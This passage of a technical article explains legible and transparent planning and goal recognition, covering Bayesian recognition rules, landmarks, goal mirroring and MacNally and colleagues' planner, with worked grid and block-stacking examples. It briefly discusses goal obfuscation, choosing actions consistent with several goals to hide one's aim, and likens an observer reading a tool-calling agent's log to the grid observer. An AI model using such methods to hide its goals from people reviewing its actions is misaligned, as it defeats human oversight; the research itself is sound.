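# Transparent and legible planning: choosing actions that show or hide an agent's goal

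## Plans, goals and observers

Legible planning is a part of automated planning, the field of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions before carrying it out. An ordinary planner looks for an efficient way to reach a goal. A legible planner also prefers actions that let an observer recognize the goal early. A planner that can predict what an observer will infer can also hide its goal by choosing actions consistent with several goals, which researchers call goal obfuscation.

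In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) describe two people, A and B, walking towards each other in a corridor. A has already decided on which side to pass B, and can move over early, so that B sees which side A has chosen, or late, so that B has to guess. People seldom announce such a decision; they just move over. MacNally and colleagues want robots to do the same, partly because a message needs a protocol that both sides know in full, and because a person supervising a team of robots could not follow them all broadcasting their intentions at once. Showing intentions through actions needs only some agreement about what natural behaviour looks like.

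People also have everyday reasons to hide information from observers. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) gives the example of an eavesdropper who works out somebody's password by timing the gaps between their keystrokes on a remote connection.

### The planning problem

Most of this work builds on the classical planning problem, which consists of a start state, a goal condition and a set of actions with known preconditions, deterministic effects and costs. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write it as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩:

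- F is a set of facts, statements such as "the agent is in cell (0,0)" that are either true or false. A state is the set of facts that hold at some moment, and any fact missing from the set is false.
- A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), the facts that must hold before the agent can take it; add effects adds(a), the facts it makes true; and delete effects dels(a), the facts it makes false.
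- I is the start state.
- G is the goal, a set of facts that must hold at the end. Facts outside G may come out either way, so many different states can satisfy one goal.
- C gives every action a cost greater than zero.

An agent can take action a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s. The action removes the facts in dels(a) and then adds those in adds(a), producing the state (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads in this way from I to a state satisfying G. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal costs less. Often many plans tie for the lowest cost, and a legible planner can choose among them to make its goal clearer.

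The definition assumes that actions never fail, that chance plays no part, and that the agent knows the start state completely. These assumptions let planning programs search quite large problems. Finding an optimal plan is still much harder than finding a reasonably good one, so researchers often use planners that return good plans without guaranteeing that they are optimal.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for writing such problems. Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) wrote its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition held that year, hoping that researchers would build standard sets of problems and test their planners on them. The language has changed with later competitions. The ICAPS planning conference's page *PDDL papers* lists a cut-down version for the 2000 competition, without many of the features that nobody had used in the first one.

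A PDDL description has two parts. The domain part defines the kinds of facts and actions that every problem in a family shares, and the problem part gives one start state and one goal. A well-informed observer starts out knowing roughly what the two parts contain, except for the goal.

### The actor, the observer and the candidate goals

The actor is the agent that acts, and the observer is the person or program that watches and tries to infer the actor's goal. Researchers call this inference goal recognition. Plan recognition also infers the actor's remaining steps, though many authors use the two names interchangeably. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) describes plan recognition as planning in reverse, because a recogniser starts with some actions and looks for the goal that explains them, instead of starting with a goal and looking for actions.

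In their formulation, the observer knows the planning domain, the start state, a finite set of candidate goals, and the sequence of actions observed so far. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) adopts this formulation and also explicitly assumes that exactly one candidate is the true goal and that the observer does not know which.

An observer of this kind can only choose among the goals on its list of candidates, however odd the actor's actions look. In experiments the researchers supply the list, and it is usually short. The test problems that Ramírez and Geffner used in 2010 had between 2 and 20 candidates on average, depending on the domain. The actor also needs the list, because an action can single out a goal only from the alternatives that the observer is considering.

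### Watching through a keyhole

Recognition also depends on how the actor responds to being watched. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) drew the usual distinction between keyhole and intended recognition, which *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013) restates. In keyhole recognition, the recogniser watches an agent going about its normal business, while in intended recognition the agent cooperates and acts with the intent that the observer understand. MacNally and colleagues cite an example of intended recognition from research on toddlers. An adult repeatedly knocks into a closed cupboard to show that they want to put something inside, and a child too young for language can understand this.

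Definitions of keyhole recognition differ. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) calls a method keyhole if it assumes the actor does not know about the observer. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) also includes an actor who knows about the observer but does not care. The broader definition seems better for planning, because the actor's plan changes only when the actor starts to care what the observer will think. A commuter who has noticed the station cameras but does not care about them takes the same route to the platform as one who has not noticed them. Keyhole recognition therefore means here that the actor does not take the observer into account, whether or not the actor knows about the observer. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* uses a separate term, obstructed recognition, for cases where the actor deliberately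 gets in the observer's way.

According to Albrecht and Stone, the vast majority of recognition methods are of the keyhole kind. In their work on legible planning, MacNally and colleagues drop the keyhole assumption for the actor, who chooses its actions for the observer's benefit. But they keep it for the observer, which they model with standard recognition methods that interpret every action as a step by someone who only wants to reach a goal efficiently. They left it to studies with human observers to find out whether people would interpret the same behaviour differently if they knew it was meant for them.

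### Two doors on a grid

The running example is an agent that starts at cell (0,0) of a grid with no walls. It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. It wants to reach either door L at (−2,4) or door R at (2,4). The observer knows all of this and sees every move, but does not know which door the agent wants.

```
L  .  .  .  R     row 4
.  .  .  .  .     row 3
.  .  .  .  .     row 2
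.  .  .  .  .     row 1
.  .  S  .  .     row 0
```

S marks the start, and the grid continues beyond the drawing on every side. As a planning problem, the example has one fact per cell, "the agent is at this cell", and a single kind of action, which PDDL expresses like this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (adjacent ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))
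```

A planner fills in the two blanks with every pair of neighbouring cells, so the step from (0,0) to (0,1) and the step from (0,1) to (0,2) are distinct actions, even though both go up. This simplifies some of the bookkeeping later, because an agent walking straight to a door never takes the same action twice.

Suppose the agent wants door L. It must move two cells left and four cells up, so every plan needs at least six moves, and any plan with exactly two left moves and four up moves, in any order, is optimal.

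In the first, the agent begins by moving left to (−1,0). L is then five moves away, for a total of six, which is the minimum. Door R is seven moves away, for a total of eight, two more than the minimum for R. No optimal plan for R contains a left move, so an observer who assumes that the agent wastes no steps can rule out R after one action.

In the second, the agent starts by going up to (0,1). L and R are now both five moves away. This step is as efficient as going left, but it fits an optimal plan for either door, so the observer learns nothing about which one is the goal. The agent can keep going up as far as (0,4), level with both doors, and only the fifth move will reveal its goal.

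There are fifteen optimal plans for L, and they differ only in when the left moves come. The first left move is the one that rules out R:

| Up moves before the first left move | Optimal plans for L | Move that rules out R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | first |
| 1 | 4 | second |
| 2 | 3 | third |
| 3 | 2 | fourth |
| 4 | 1 | fifth |

An ordinary planner has no reason to prefer any row of this table, because every plan in it takes 6 steps. Ten of the fifteen plans start with an uninformative step. A legible planner would choose from the top row, which adds no steps on this grid. Walls, or doors in other positions, can make the revealing route longer than the shortest one, and then the actor has to weigh clarity against length.

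The observer's assumptions also affect what it can infer from the agent's first step. If the observer thinks that the agent sometimes wanders, a step to the left makes L more plausible but doesn't rule out R. Adding candidate goals can also make the step ambiguous. With a third door at (−4,4), going left first is optimal for both that door and L, so the first move of the same plan no longer shows which door the agent wants.

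### From recognising goals to revealing them

Early recognition programs relied on a plan library, a collection of recipes written in advance. Goldman and colleagues give a sample library for a space station, in which opening a certain access panel and starting a certain generator could begin a plan for more power or one for more oxygen. Libraries are tedious to write, as Albrecht and Stone point out, and an agent may do something that the library lacks. Ramírez and Geffner removed the need for a library in 2009. Their observer uses a description of the domain to check, for each candidate goal, whether some optimal plan for it fits the observed actions. An ordinary planner can do this with small modifications. However, one wasteful step could eliminate the true goal. Their 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, fixed this by ranking the candidates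 by probability instead of eliminating them.

In 2013, Anca Dragan and colleagues gave the idea of acting so as to be recognised a mathematical form in their work on legible robot arm movements. Planners for discrete actions, like those on the grid, followed from 2018 onwards. In transparent planning, MacNally and colleagues put a recogniser of the Ramírez and Geffner kind inside the planner, so that the actor can work out how each possible action would change the observer's beliefs. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* covers both revealing and hiding goals, for an observer who knows the actor's planning model but receives only partial observations, and only after the actor has finished. More recently, *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) uses ideas from recognition to guide the search of ordinary planners, which have no observer to consider.

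The formalism does not require a physical agent. Sreedharan and colleagues mostly write about robots, but they note that software agents can use the same methods. A tool-calling agent is a language model that acts by issuing calls to software functions, such as reading a file or sending a message. Its calls are discrete actions in a definite order. A person or program going through the log is in much the same position as the observer of the grid, because reading a file may serve many purposes, while sending it to a particular address may serve only one. It therefore makes sense to ask how early such an agent's calls reveal its goal. The answer is not obvious, because the observer of the grid started with an exact model of every action and knew that the goal was one of two doors. Someone reading a log of tool calls may have neither an exact model nor a list of possible goals.

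## How an observer infers a goal from actions

The observer of the grid could reject door R after one step to the left, because no shortest route to R starts that way. In larger problems nobody can list the routes by eye, so the observer uses a planner. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that contains the actions seen so far. The observer then compares that plan's cost with a baseline, which is either the lowest cost of any plan for the goal or the lowest cost of a plan that does not contain those actions. If the plan containing the observed actions costs much more than the baseline, the actor probably has a different goal.

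For a goal G and a sequence of observed actions O, the calculation uses these costs:

- c(G) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G.
- c(G,O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains O.
- c(G,¬O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not contain O.

A plan contains O if the observed actions appear in it in the same order, with any number of other actions before, between or after them. This definition allows for the observer missing some of the actor's actions.

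Bayes' rule turns this evidence into probabilities:

```
P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)
```

P(G) is the prior, the probability that the observer assigned to G before seeing anything. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the actor wanted G. The constant α scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 over all candidate goals, and P(G | O) is the posterior, the observer's new probability for G. Researchers have proposed several likelihoods for this rule. MacNally and colleagues call a likelihood rule together with a set of priors an observer stereotype, because it is the actor's assumption about how the observer reasons. They tried their planner with three observer stereotypes.

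### The strict rule

The 2009 rule of Ramírez and Geffner keeps a goal G only if some optimal plan for G fits the observations O, which is equivalent to c(G,O) = c(G). As a likelihood, this is 1 for goals that pass and 0 for goals that fail. In one of their examples, an actor starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G, but misses everything in between. I and K each have an optimal plan that contains both moves, but C does not, so the rule eliminates C.

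In another example, an actor rearranges lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 actions. The observer sees the actor take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that contains all three actions.

The strict rule narrows the list of candidates quickly if the actor is efficient. It was tested on a larger set of word puzzles, with about 20 candidates each and observations sampled from optimal plans. Seeing a tenth of the actions left about 10 words, and seeing half left about 2. The exact calculation took 20 minutes or more per puzzle. A rough estimate that skips the search took a third of a second, and when a tenth of the actions were seen, its answers overlapped the exact ones by 76%.

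If the actor is inefficient, the observer may rule out every goal. In a later example, an agent crosses an 11 by 11 grid with six possible destinations. It drifts towards the one labelled E, but its path is not a shortest path to any of the six. Every likelihood is then 0, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by 0 and gives no probabilities for the goals.

### The soft rule

To rank the goals by probability, Ramírez and Geffner assumed in 2010 that an actor is more likely to follow a cheap plan than an expensive one. They gave the two possibilities, that the actor's plan contains O and that it does not, these probabilities:

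```
P(O | G)  = α′ · exp{−β · c(G,O)}
P(¬O | G) = α′ · exp{−β · c(G,¬O)}
```

The constant α′ makes the two add up to 1, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the observer expects the actor to prefer cheap plans. Solving for α′ gives the likelihood in one line:

```
P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp{β · Δ}),   where Δ = c(G,O) − c(G,¬O)
```

Δ is the extra cost of complying with the observations. When Δ is 0, the likelihood is one half. The likelihood falls towards 0 as Δ grows and rises towards 1 as Δ becomes more negative. Δ is negative when avoiding the observed actions would cost the actor more than taking them.

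MacNally and colleagues print this formula with −β·Δ in the exponent and the same definition of Δ, which would make a goal more likely as Δ increases. That looks like a misprint, because they write that the observer prefers goals with a small Δ. The printed formula would also give absurd results on the grid, where one step towards door L would lower the probability of L from 0.5 to 0.36.

An ordinary planner can find both costs without modification. For each observed action, the observer adds a new fact to the planning problem, recording that the actor has taken that action and all the observed ones before it. A plan contains all of O exactly when the last of these facts is true at the end. The planner therefore solves the problem twice for each candidate goal, once with that last fact added to the goal and once with its negation added, or 2|G| problems for |G| candidates.

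### The two doors with numbers

Suppose that β is 1 and that the observer of the grid starts by giving each of the two doors a probability of 0.5. If the agent steps left, the cheapest plan for L that contains this step costs 6, and so does the cheapest one that avoids it, so Δ is 0. For R, the cheapest plan containing the step costs 8 and the cheapest one avoiding it costs 6, so Δ is 2. The likelihoods are 1/(1 + e⁰) = 0.5 for L and 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 for R, and Bayes' rule gives L a posterior of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.12) ≈ 0.81. The same steps give the other rows:

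| Moves seen | Δ for L | Δ for R | P(O given L) | P(O given R) | Posterior of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One left | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Two left | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| One to four up | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four up, one left | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Four up, two left | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

In the last row, the agent is at door L, but the observer still assigns R a probability of about 0.03. A plan for R can pass through L, and the soft rule gives such a plan a low but nonzero probability.

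The figures depend on β and the priors. One step left would raise the probability of L to only 0.65 with β at 0.5, but to 0.97 with β at 2. If the observer began by giving R a probability of 0.9, because most people use that door, the probability of L would be 0.32 after one step left and 0.76 after two.

On this grid the baselines c(G,¬O) and c(G) give the same result because both are 6 for each door. They give different results if there is a third door, M, straight ahead at (0,4). A step up fits an optimal plan for all three doors, so a comparison with c(G) leaves each at one third. With c(G,¬O), an agent that wants M needs 6 moves instead of 4 if it does not go up first, so Δ for M is −2 and its likelihood is 0.88. The posterior of M rises to 0.47, while L and R fall to 0.27 each. The step is stronger evidence for M because an agent that wants L could just as well have gone left. Ramírez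 and Geffner chose the baseline c(G,¬O) to capture this difference.

The soft rule compares only the lowest-cost plan on each side and ignores how many plans there are. Five of the fifteen shortest plans for L start with a step to the left, so an agent choosing among them at random would start that way a third of the time, but the rule gives the step a likelihood of one half. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and consider the approximation reasonable if low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and there are no such ties.

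In their experiments the rule worked well with an optimal planner. In one set of problems, a hacker pursues one of 15 combinations of attacks on a group of servers. With a tenth of the hacker's actions visible, the true goal was always among the candidates ranked most likely, and on average 1.8 candidates tied for first. The optimal planner was slower on word puzzles with 20 candidates, taking 20 to 35 minutes per puzzle, but it always had the true word among its top candidates. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute. It never had the true word among its top candidates with a tenth of the actions visible, and did so 73% of the time with all of them visible. On the other problems its results were much closer to the optimal planner's. Since Δ is the difference between two costs, a planner that overestimates just one of them can make the wrong goal look best.

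These tests say little about early recognition, because the visible actions came from anywhere in the plan, including its end.

### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a given goal must include. If walls closed off the start cell on three sides, the first step up would be a landmark for both doors. The soft rule then requires the cost of a plan that avoids this step, but no such plan exists, so c(G,¬O) is infinite. The formula still works, since Δ becomes −∞ and the likelihood becomes 1. Ramírez and Geffner call such a goal a perfect predictor of the observations.

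The difficulty is computing time. A planner may have to search every possibility to establish that no plan exists, and the search can take nearly as long when the actor can avoid a landmark only by a very long detour. MacNally and colleagues point out that run-times can increase significantly in such cases. With the start cell walled in, the observer would run two searches that find no plan, one for each door, and both likelihoods would equal 1, leaving the posteriors at 0.5.

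Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Landmark-Based Heuristics for Goal Recognition* (2017), used landmarks directly as evidence of the actor's goal. Their program extracts the landmarks for each candidate goal once, at the start, then marks them as achieved when they appear among the preconditions or effects of an observed action. Because landmarks often have a fixed order, it can also mark earlier ones that the observer never saw. For example, if every plan must pass through B before C, an actor at C has already been at B.

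Their simpler score averages the share of landmarks achieved for each part of a goal. Suppose an actor is stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, and the observer sees it take E off A and put E on D. For RED, the actor has achieved the only landmark for having R clear, all three for having E on D, one of three for having R on E, and one of three for having D on the table. The average is (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓)/4, or about 0.67, compared with 0.54 for BED and 0.58 for SAD. The program returns every goal within a chosen margin of the best score, so a margin of 0.1 would keep RED and SAD and drop BED. Another score gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share.

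These scores are not probabilities. MacNally and colleagues adapted the idea into a likelihood:

```
P(O | G) ∝ |O ∩ L(G)| / |{G′ : L(G′) ∩ L(G) ≠ ∅}|
```

L(G) is the set of landmarks for G. The numerator is the number of these landmarks that the observations cover, and the denominator is the number of candidate goals, including G, that share at least one landmark with G.

The landmark rule needs no planning during recognition. Pereira and colleagues report that their methods ran orders of magnitude faster than the 2009 approach and recognised goals more accurately. Finding every landmark is as hard in the worst case as deciding whether a plan exists, so in practice programs find only a subset.

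The rule works best in problems with many unavoidable steps, such as block stacking. On the open grid it is nearly useless, because an agent can avoid every cell except the start and the door. The observer would learn nothing from five moves towards L and would identify the goal only when the agent arrived. A wall around L with a single gap would help, since the gap would be a landmark for L.

### Following an actor step by step

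An observer who receives the actions one at a time has to update the posterior after each one. With the soft rule, this means solving two planning problems per candidate at every step, or 2|O||G| in total, which is 480 for 12 actions and 20 candidates. An actor that wants to predict the observer's reaction has to solve the same number for each course of action it considers.

Goal mirroring removes about half of this work. In *Online Recognition of Navigation Goals Through Goal Mirroring*, Vered and Kaminka (2017) call the planner once per candidate goal at the start to find an ideal plan. After each observation, they plan a new route from the actor's current position to each candidate and join it to the actions seen so far. The closer this joined plan is to the ideal one, the higher the goal ranks. This takes (|O| + 1)|G| planner calls, or 260 in the example above. After one step left on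 the grid, the joined plan for L costs 1 + 5 = 6, the same as its ideal plan, while the joined plan for R costs 1 + 7 = 8, compared with 6 for its ideal plan.

The method never needs a plan that avoids the observed actions, so the landmark problem does not arise. But without that comparison, it can fail to separate the goals. With the third door at (0,4), an agent walking straight up matches the ideal plans for M, L and R equally well, and the three goals stay tied even when the agent is standing in front of M.

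Vered and Kaminka save planner calls in two other ways. If a new observation fits the plans already computed, they keep the old ranking. If the actor moves away from a goal or past it, they stop considering that goal. In simulated three-dimensional navigation, the two methods together cut both run-time and planner calls by over 80%. Dropping a goal is risky if the actor may turn back. Vered, Pereira and colleagues extended goal mirroring to discrete problems. In *Online Goal Recognition as Reasoning over Landmarks* (2018), they use landmarks to decide which goals the actor has passed, and restore a goal if the actor backtracks.

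### When the actor is uncertain too

*Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) drops the classical assumptions that the actor knows the state of the world and that its actions always work. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, actions have chance outcomes and the actor gets only incomplete evidence about the state. The actor therefore acts on a belief, a probability distribution over states that it updates as evidence comes in.

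In their example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. He overlooks an item in the drawer he opens one time in five. The observer's priors are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for both. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Reopening a drawer would be pointless if he knew where everything was, but it makes sense if he may have missed A the first time. The posteriors are 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both.

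To compute the likelihoods, the planner first works out Q(a,b) for each goal, the expected cost of reaching it from belief b if the actor starts with action a. The observer assumes that the actor picks each action with a probability proportional to exp{−β · Q(a,b)}, so actions with lower expected cost are more likely. (The published formula omits the minus sign, which is needed because Q is a cost.) The program then simulates many runs for each goal, and the likelihood is the share of those runs that contain the observed actions in order.

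Sampling avoids two weaknesses of the soft rule. It counts all the ways of reaching a goal, weighted by how often the actor would choose them, and it does not need a plan that avoids the observations. But it handles rare behaviour poorly, because a goal gets a likelihood of 0 if none of its simulated runs contains the observations. Ramírez and Geffner also acknowledge that POMDP planners scale much worse than classical ones, though planning took only about 10 seconds for a kitchen with 69,120 states and five possible dishes.

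### What the observer takes for granted

Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, use goal recognition to work out how police could stop a fugitive who may leave a city by bus, train or plane. They assume that her possible goals form a closed list, that the police know what actions she can take, and that her plan is optimal or as close to optimal as she can manage. They say most of their assumptions are common in either goal recognition research or real applications.

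All the methods above depend on a shared action model, because the planner derives every cost and landmark from it. If a wall on the grid that the observer does not know about forced the agent to step right on its way to L, the soft rule would give R a probability of 0.81.

They differ more in how efficient they expect the actor to be. The strict rule requires optimal behaviour. The soft rule, goal mirroring and the POMDP method allow for inefficiency but count it as evidence against a goal. The landmark rule gives the same score to an agent that walks in circles before reaching a landmark as to one that goes straight there. It therefore tolerates inefficient actors, but the observer learns nothing from a detour.

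The closed list of goals is harder to relax, because Bayes' rule makes the probabilities add up to 1 over the list even if no goal on it explains the behaviour. Suppose the agent on the grid walks down, away from both doors. After four steps, a plan for either door that includes those steps costs 14 instead of 6, and the likelihood is about 0.0003 for both doors. The observer therefore still gives each door a probability of 0.5, as it did before the agent moved.

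## Transparent planning: choosing actions that reveal the goal

In MacNally and colleagues' formulation of transparent planning, the actor uses a goal recogniser to predict the observer's posterior over goals and chooses actions that move it towards the true goal. *Explicability?* (2018), which compares the many terms for understandable behaviour, treats transparency in this sense as equivalent to legibility. Unusually, though, the actor's objective is to convey its goal, and the planner leaves reaching it for later.

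### The task

MacNally and colleagues define a transparent planning task as a tuple:

```
Π = ⟨X, A, s₀, Ω, q, 𝒢, G*, P(·|·), Prob⟩
```

- X is a set of variables that describe the world, and A is the set of actions that change them. On the grid, X has one true-or-false variable per cell.
- s₀ is the start state.
- Ω and q describe what the actor can sense, for problems in which it cannot see all of X. Ω lists the variables it can sense, and q gives the probability of each reading after each action.
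- 𝒢 is the set of candidate goals, and G* is the member of 𝒢 that the actor really wants.
- P(·|·), the rule for computing the posterior, and Prob, the set of priors, make up the observer stereotype.

The tuple combines a planning problem with a goal recognition problem, so the actor can reason from the viewpoint of an observer who does not know G*.

### A hidden variable for what the observer believes

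The planner has to search for actions that lead to a particular belief. A POMDP is a natural model for this because it represents states of knowledge as probability distributions. In the drawer example, the man searching for items A and B was uncertain about the world. In transparent planning, the observer is uncertain, while the actor knows its own goal and may know everything about the world.

MacNally and colleagues represent the observer's belief about the actor's goal by adding one variable, y, to X. It has one value for each candidate goal G, written K_G and read as "the observer knows that G is the actor's goal". The actor cannot see y and has only a probability distribution over its values, which is the actor's estimate of the observer's posterior.

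With this variable, they translate the task into a goal POMDP, in which the aim is to reach a belief that satisfies some condition. In the initial belief, the world is certainly in state s₀, and y has each value K_G with probability Prob(G). On the grid with two doors, K_L and K_R start at 0.5 each. Every action changes the world in the usual way and leaves y unchanged, but it changes the probabilities of y's values, because the observer has seen one more action. A POMDP's description would normally include these probabilities, but here the planner obtains them by running a goal recogniser for every action it considers.

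The variable y does not depend on whether a goal is true in the world. When an agent stands at door L, the goal "be at L" is true, but the observer may suspect that the agent is heading to door R. If the model forced y to equal K_L in that state, the actor's estimate would no longer match the posterior that the stereotype gives.

POMDPs are hard to solve, but MacNally and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty with two restrictions. In their test problems, the actor sees every variable in X and gets no feedback about y, so nothing it senses can change its estimate of the observer's belief. Its actions also have deterministic effects. Each action therefore leads to exactly one new world state and one new posterior, and the planner can search through state-posterior pairs much as a classical planner searches through states. After one step left on the grid, the pair is the cell (−1,0) and the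 probabilities 0.81 for L and 0.19 for R.

The posterior has to be part of the pair because it depends on the route as well as on the position. An agent that reaches (−1,1) by going left and then up gives L a probability of 0.81. If it gets there by going down, left, up and up, the probability is 0.87. (These figures, like the others on the grid, use the soft rule with β at 1 and equal priors.)

The reduction also works only if the observer does nothing but watch. If the observer could nod or ask a question, the actor would learn something about y, and the planner would have to prepare for each possible response. MacNally and colleagues mention confirmation from the observer only as a signal to stop communicating and switch to an ordinary planner.

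### Deciding when the observer knows

The planner's target is a belief in which the true goal leads every rival by a clear margin. With n candidate goals, the condition is:

```
P(G* | O) ≥ 1/n + P(G′ | O)    for every other candidate G′
```

The margin of 1/n prevents the actor from satisfying the condition before doing anything when the priors are equal. A condition requiring only that no candidate be more probable than the true goal would already hold then, because all the goals start with the same probability.

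For two goals the margin is 0.5, so the true goal needs a probability of at least 0.75. One step left already raises it to 0.81. An agent that goes up first reaches 0.75 only on its fifth move.

The condition becomes much weaker as the list of candidate goals grows. With ten candidates the margin is 0.1, so the condition holds if the true goal has a probability of 0.19 and the other nine have 0.09 each. The observer then thinks it about four times as likely that the actor wants something else. On a long list, it is therefore more accurate to say that the planner has made the true goal the clear favourite than that it has convinced the observer.

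### Scoring a plan

Plans that meet the condition can still differ in how quickly they inform the observer. MacNally and colleagues score them by the distance between the observer's belief and complete certainty. They treat the posterior as a point with one coordinate per candidate goal. The target point has 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others, and the reward for a belief is minus the ordinary Euclidean distance to the target:

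```
R(b) = −√( (1 − P(G*|O))² + sum over G′ ≠ G* of P(G′|O)² )
```

The reward is 0 if the observer is certain of the true goal and negative otherwise. With two goals the formula simplifies to −√2 · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the true goal. The utility of a plan is the average reward over its actions:

```
u(π) = ( R(b₁) + R(b₂) + … + R(b_m) ) / m
```

Here b₁ is the belief after the first action and b_m is the belief after the last. The best plan is the one with the highest utility, which does not depend on action costs.

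Comparing two six-move plans for door L shows what this rewards. One goes left twice and then up four times, and the other goes up four times and then left twice.

| Move | Left first: probability of L | Reward | Up first: probability of L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.272 | 0.50 | −0.707 |
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.049 | 0.50 | −0.707 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.049 | 0.50 | −0.707 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −0.049 | 0.50 | −0.707 |
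| 5 | 0.97 | −0.049 | 0.81 | −0.272 |
| 6 | 0.97 | −0.049 | 0.97 | −0.049 |
| Average | | −0.086 | | −0.525 |

Both plans have a cost of 6 and leave the observer with the same final belief. The left-first plan scores much better because the observer has the right belief for longer.

An average of this kind can also reward behaviour nobody would want. Suppose the agent walks left six times and never goes up. It finishes at (−6,0), eight moves from door L, two more than when it started. Its utility is −0.071, better than the −0.086 of the plan that reaches the door. Going past L's column is wasteful whichever door the agent wants, but under the soft rule the waste counts proportionally more against R than against L, so the probability of L rises from 0.965 to 0.982. Every further step left would raise the average a little more.

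The planner would not do this, because its search ends as soon as it finds a state that meets the margin condition. On the grid, the actor would step left once and stop. But the utility alone does not keep the actor near its goal, and it determines what the actor does in problems where the condition is hard to meet.

The same method could in principle hide a goal by moving the target point to a belief that spreads probability over several goals. MacNally and colleagues note this but found it hard to think of meaningful cases with an entirely passive observer.

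### Searching for the next action

The planner works online. It searches ahead from the current situation, takes the first action of the best plan it has found, then searches again. It uses best-first width search, which sorts the states it has yet to explore by how novel they are.

The novelty of a state is the size of the smallest set of facts that are all true in it but were not all true in any state the search generated earlier. If a single fact is true for the first time, the novelty is 1. If every fact has appeared before but some pair of facts has never appeared together, it is 2. MacNally and colleagues add the posterior probabilities of the goals to the facts, rounded to two decimals to keep the number of values finite. A state can therefore count as novel even if the search has already seen the same physical arrangement, as long as some goal has a probability it has not had before.

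They also discard every state with a novelty above 1. The remaining states are all equally novel, and the search explores them in order of utility. If a state meets the margin condition, the search stops and returns the first action on the way to it. If the search runs out of states, it returns the first action towards the state with the highest utility.

Discarding states makes the search fast, because the number of states with novelty 1 grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it can also remove the only route to a solution. In *A Polynomial Planning Algorithm that Beats LAMA and FF*, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2017) tested a similar search, which counts novelty differently, on 1,676 classical planning problems from past competitions. The version that kept only novelty 1 solved 1,234 of them. It ended without a plan on 374, taking less than a tenth of a second on 220 of those.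 Failure is less serious for the transparent planner, which needs only a good next action and can always head for the best state found so far.

### Estimating the costs

For every state the search generates, the soft rule needs c(G,O) and c(G,¬O) for each candidate goal. Solving a planning problem for each value would take far too long. MacNally and colleagues identify this as the main computational bottleneck and use estimates instead.

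The estimates come from a simplified version of the planning problem in which actions never make any fact false. An agent that has stepped left from (0,0) on the grid is then at both (−1,0) and (0,0). A planner can solve such problems quickly, though not always optimally (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2017, *Best-First Width Search*), and the cost of the solution estimates the real cost.

This works reasonably well for c(G,O), but not for c(G,¬O). The requirement to avoid the observed actions is satisfied at the start, and it stays satisfied because the simplified problem never makes a true fact false. The requirement therefore adds nothing to the estimate.

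MacNally and colleagues found a way to make the estimated cost reflect the requirement that a plan depart from the observed sequence, meaning that it does something else at some point in the sequence. For each observed action, the program assumes the actor has followed the sequence up to that point, and forbids that action until the actor has taken a different one. It adds the cost of the actions up to that point to the estimated cost of reaching the goal from there. The lowest total over all the points of departure becomes c(G,¬O). The program can reuse the best total from the preceding state in the search, so each new state needs only one new estimate per goal.

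The estimates are still rough. In the version of the grid with a third door M at (0,4), an agent that avoids going straight up from the start needs 6 moves to reach M. The simplified problem gives 5, because in it an agent that steps left also remains at the start and can then go up. Δ for M is then −1 instead of −2, so the observer in the planner's model treats a step up as weaker evidence for M than it should.

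### BASH or HABS

In an example from MacNally and colleagues, a robot's goal could be to stack four lettered blocks to spell either BASH or HABS, reading down the tower. Its real goal is BASH, and block H starts on top of block B.

Picking up H and putting it on the table is the most efficient first move for either word, so it doesn't help the observer tell which one the robot is building. The robot picks up S instead. Some optimal plan for BASH starts this way, but none for HABS does, so the observer begins to favour BASH. The robot then puts S on H, and A on S. The tower now spells ASH, with B underneath.

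This is a clear signal, since ASH is most of the word BASH, but it doesn't help the robot build BASH. B has to go on top of A but is at the bottom of the tower, so the robot must take all the other blocks off and start again. If picking up a block and putting it down count as one action each, the robot needs six actions to dismantle the tower and another six to build the word.

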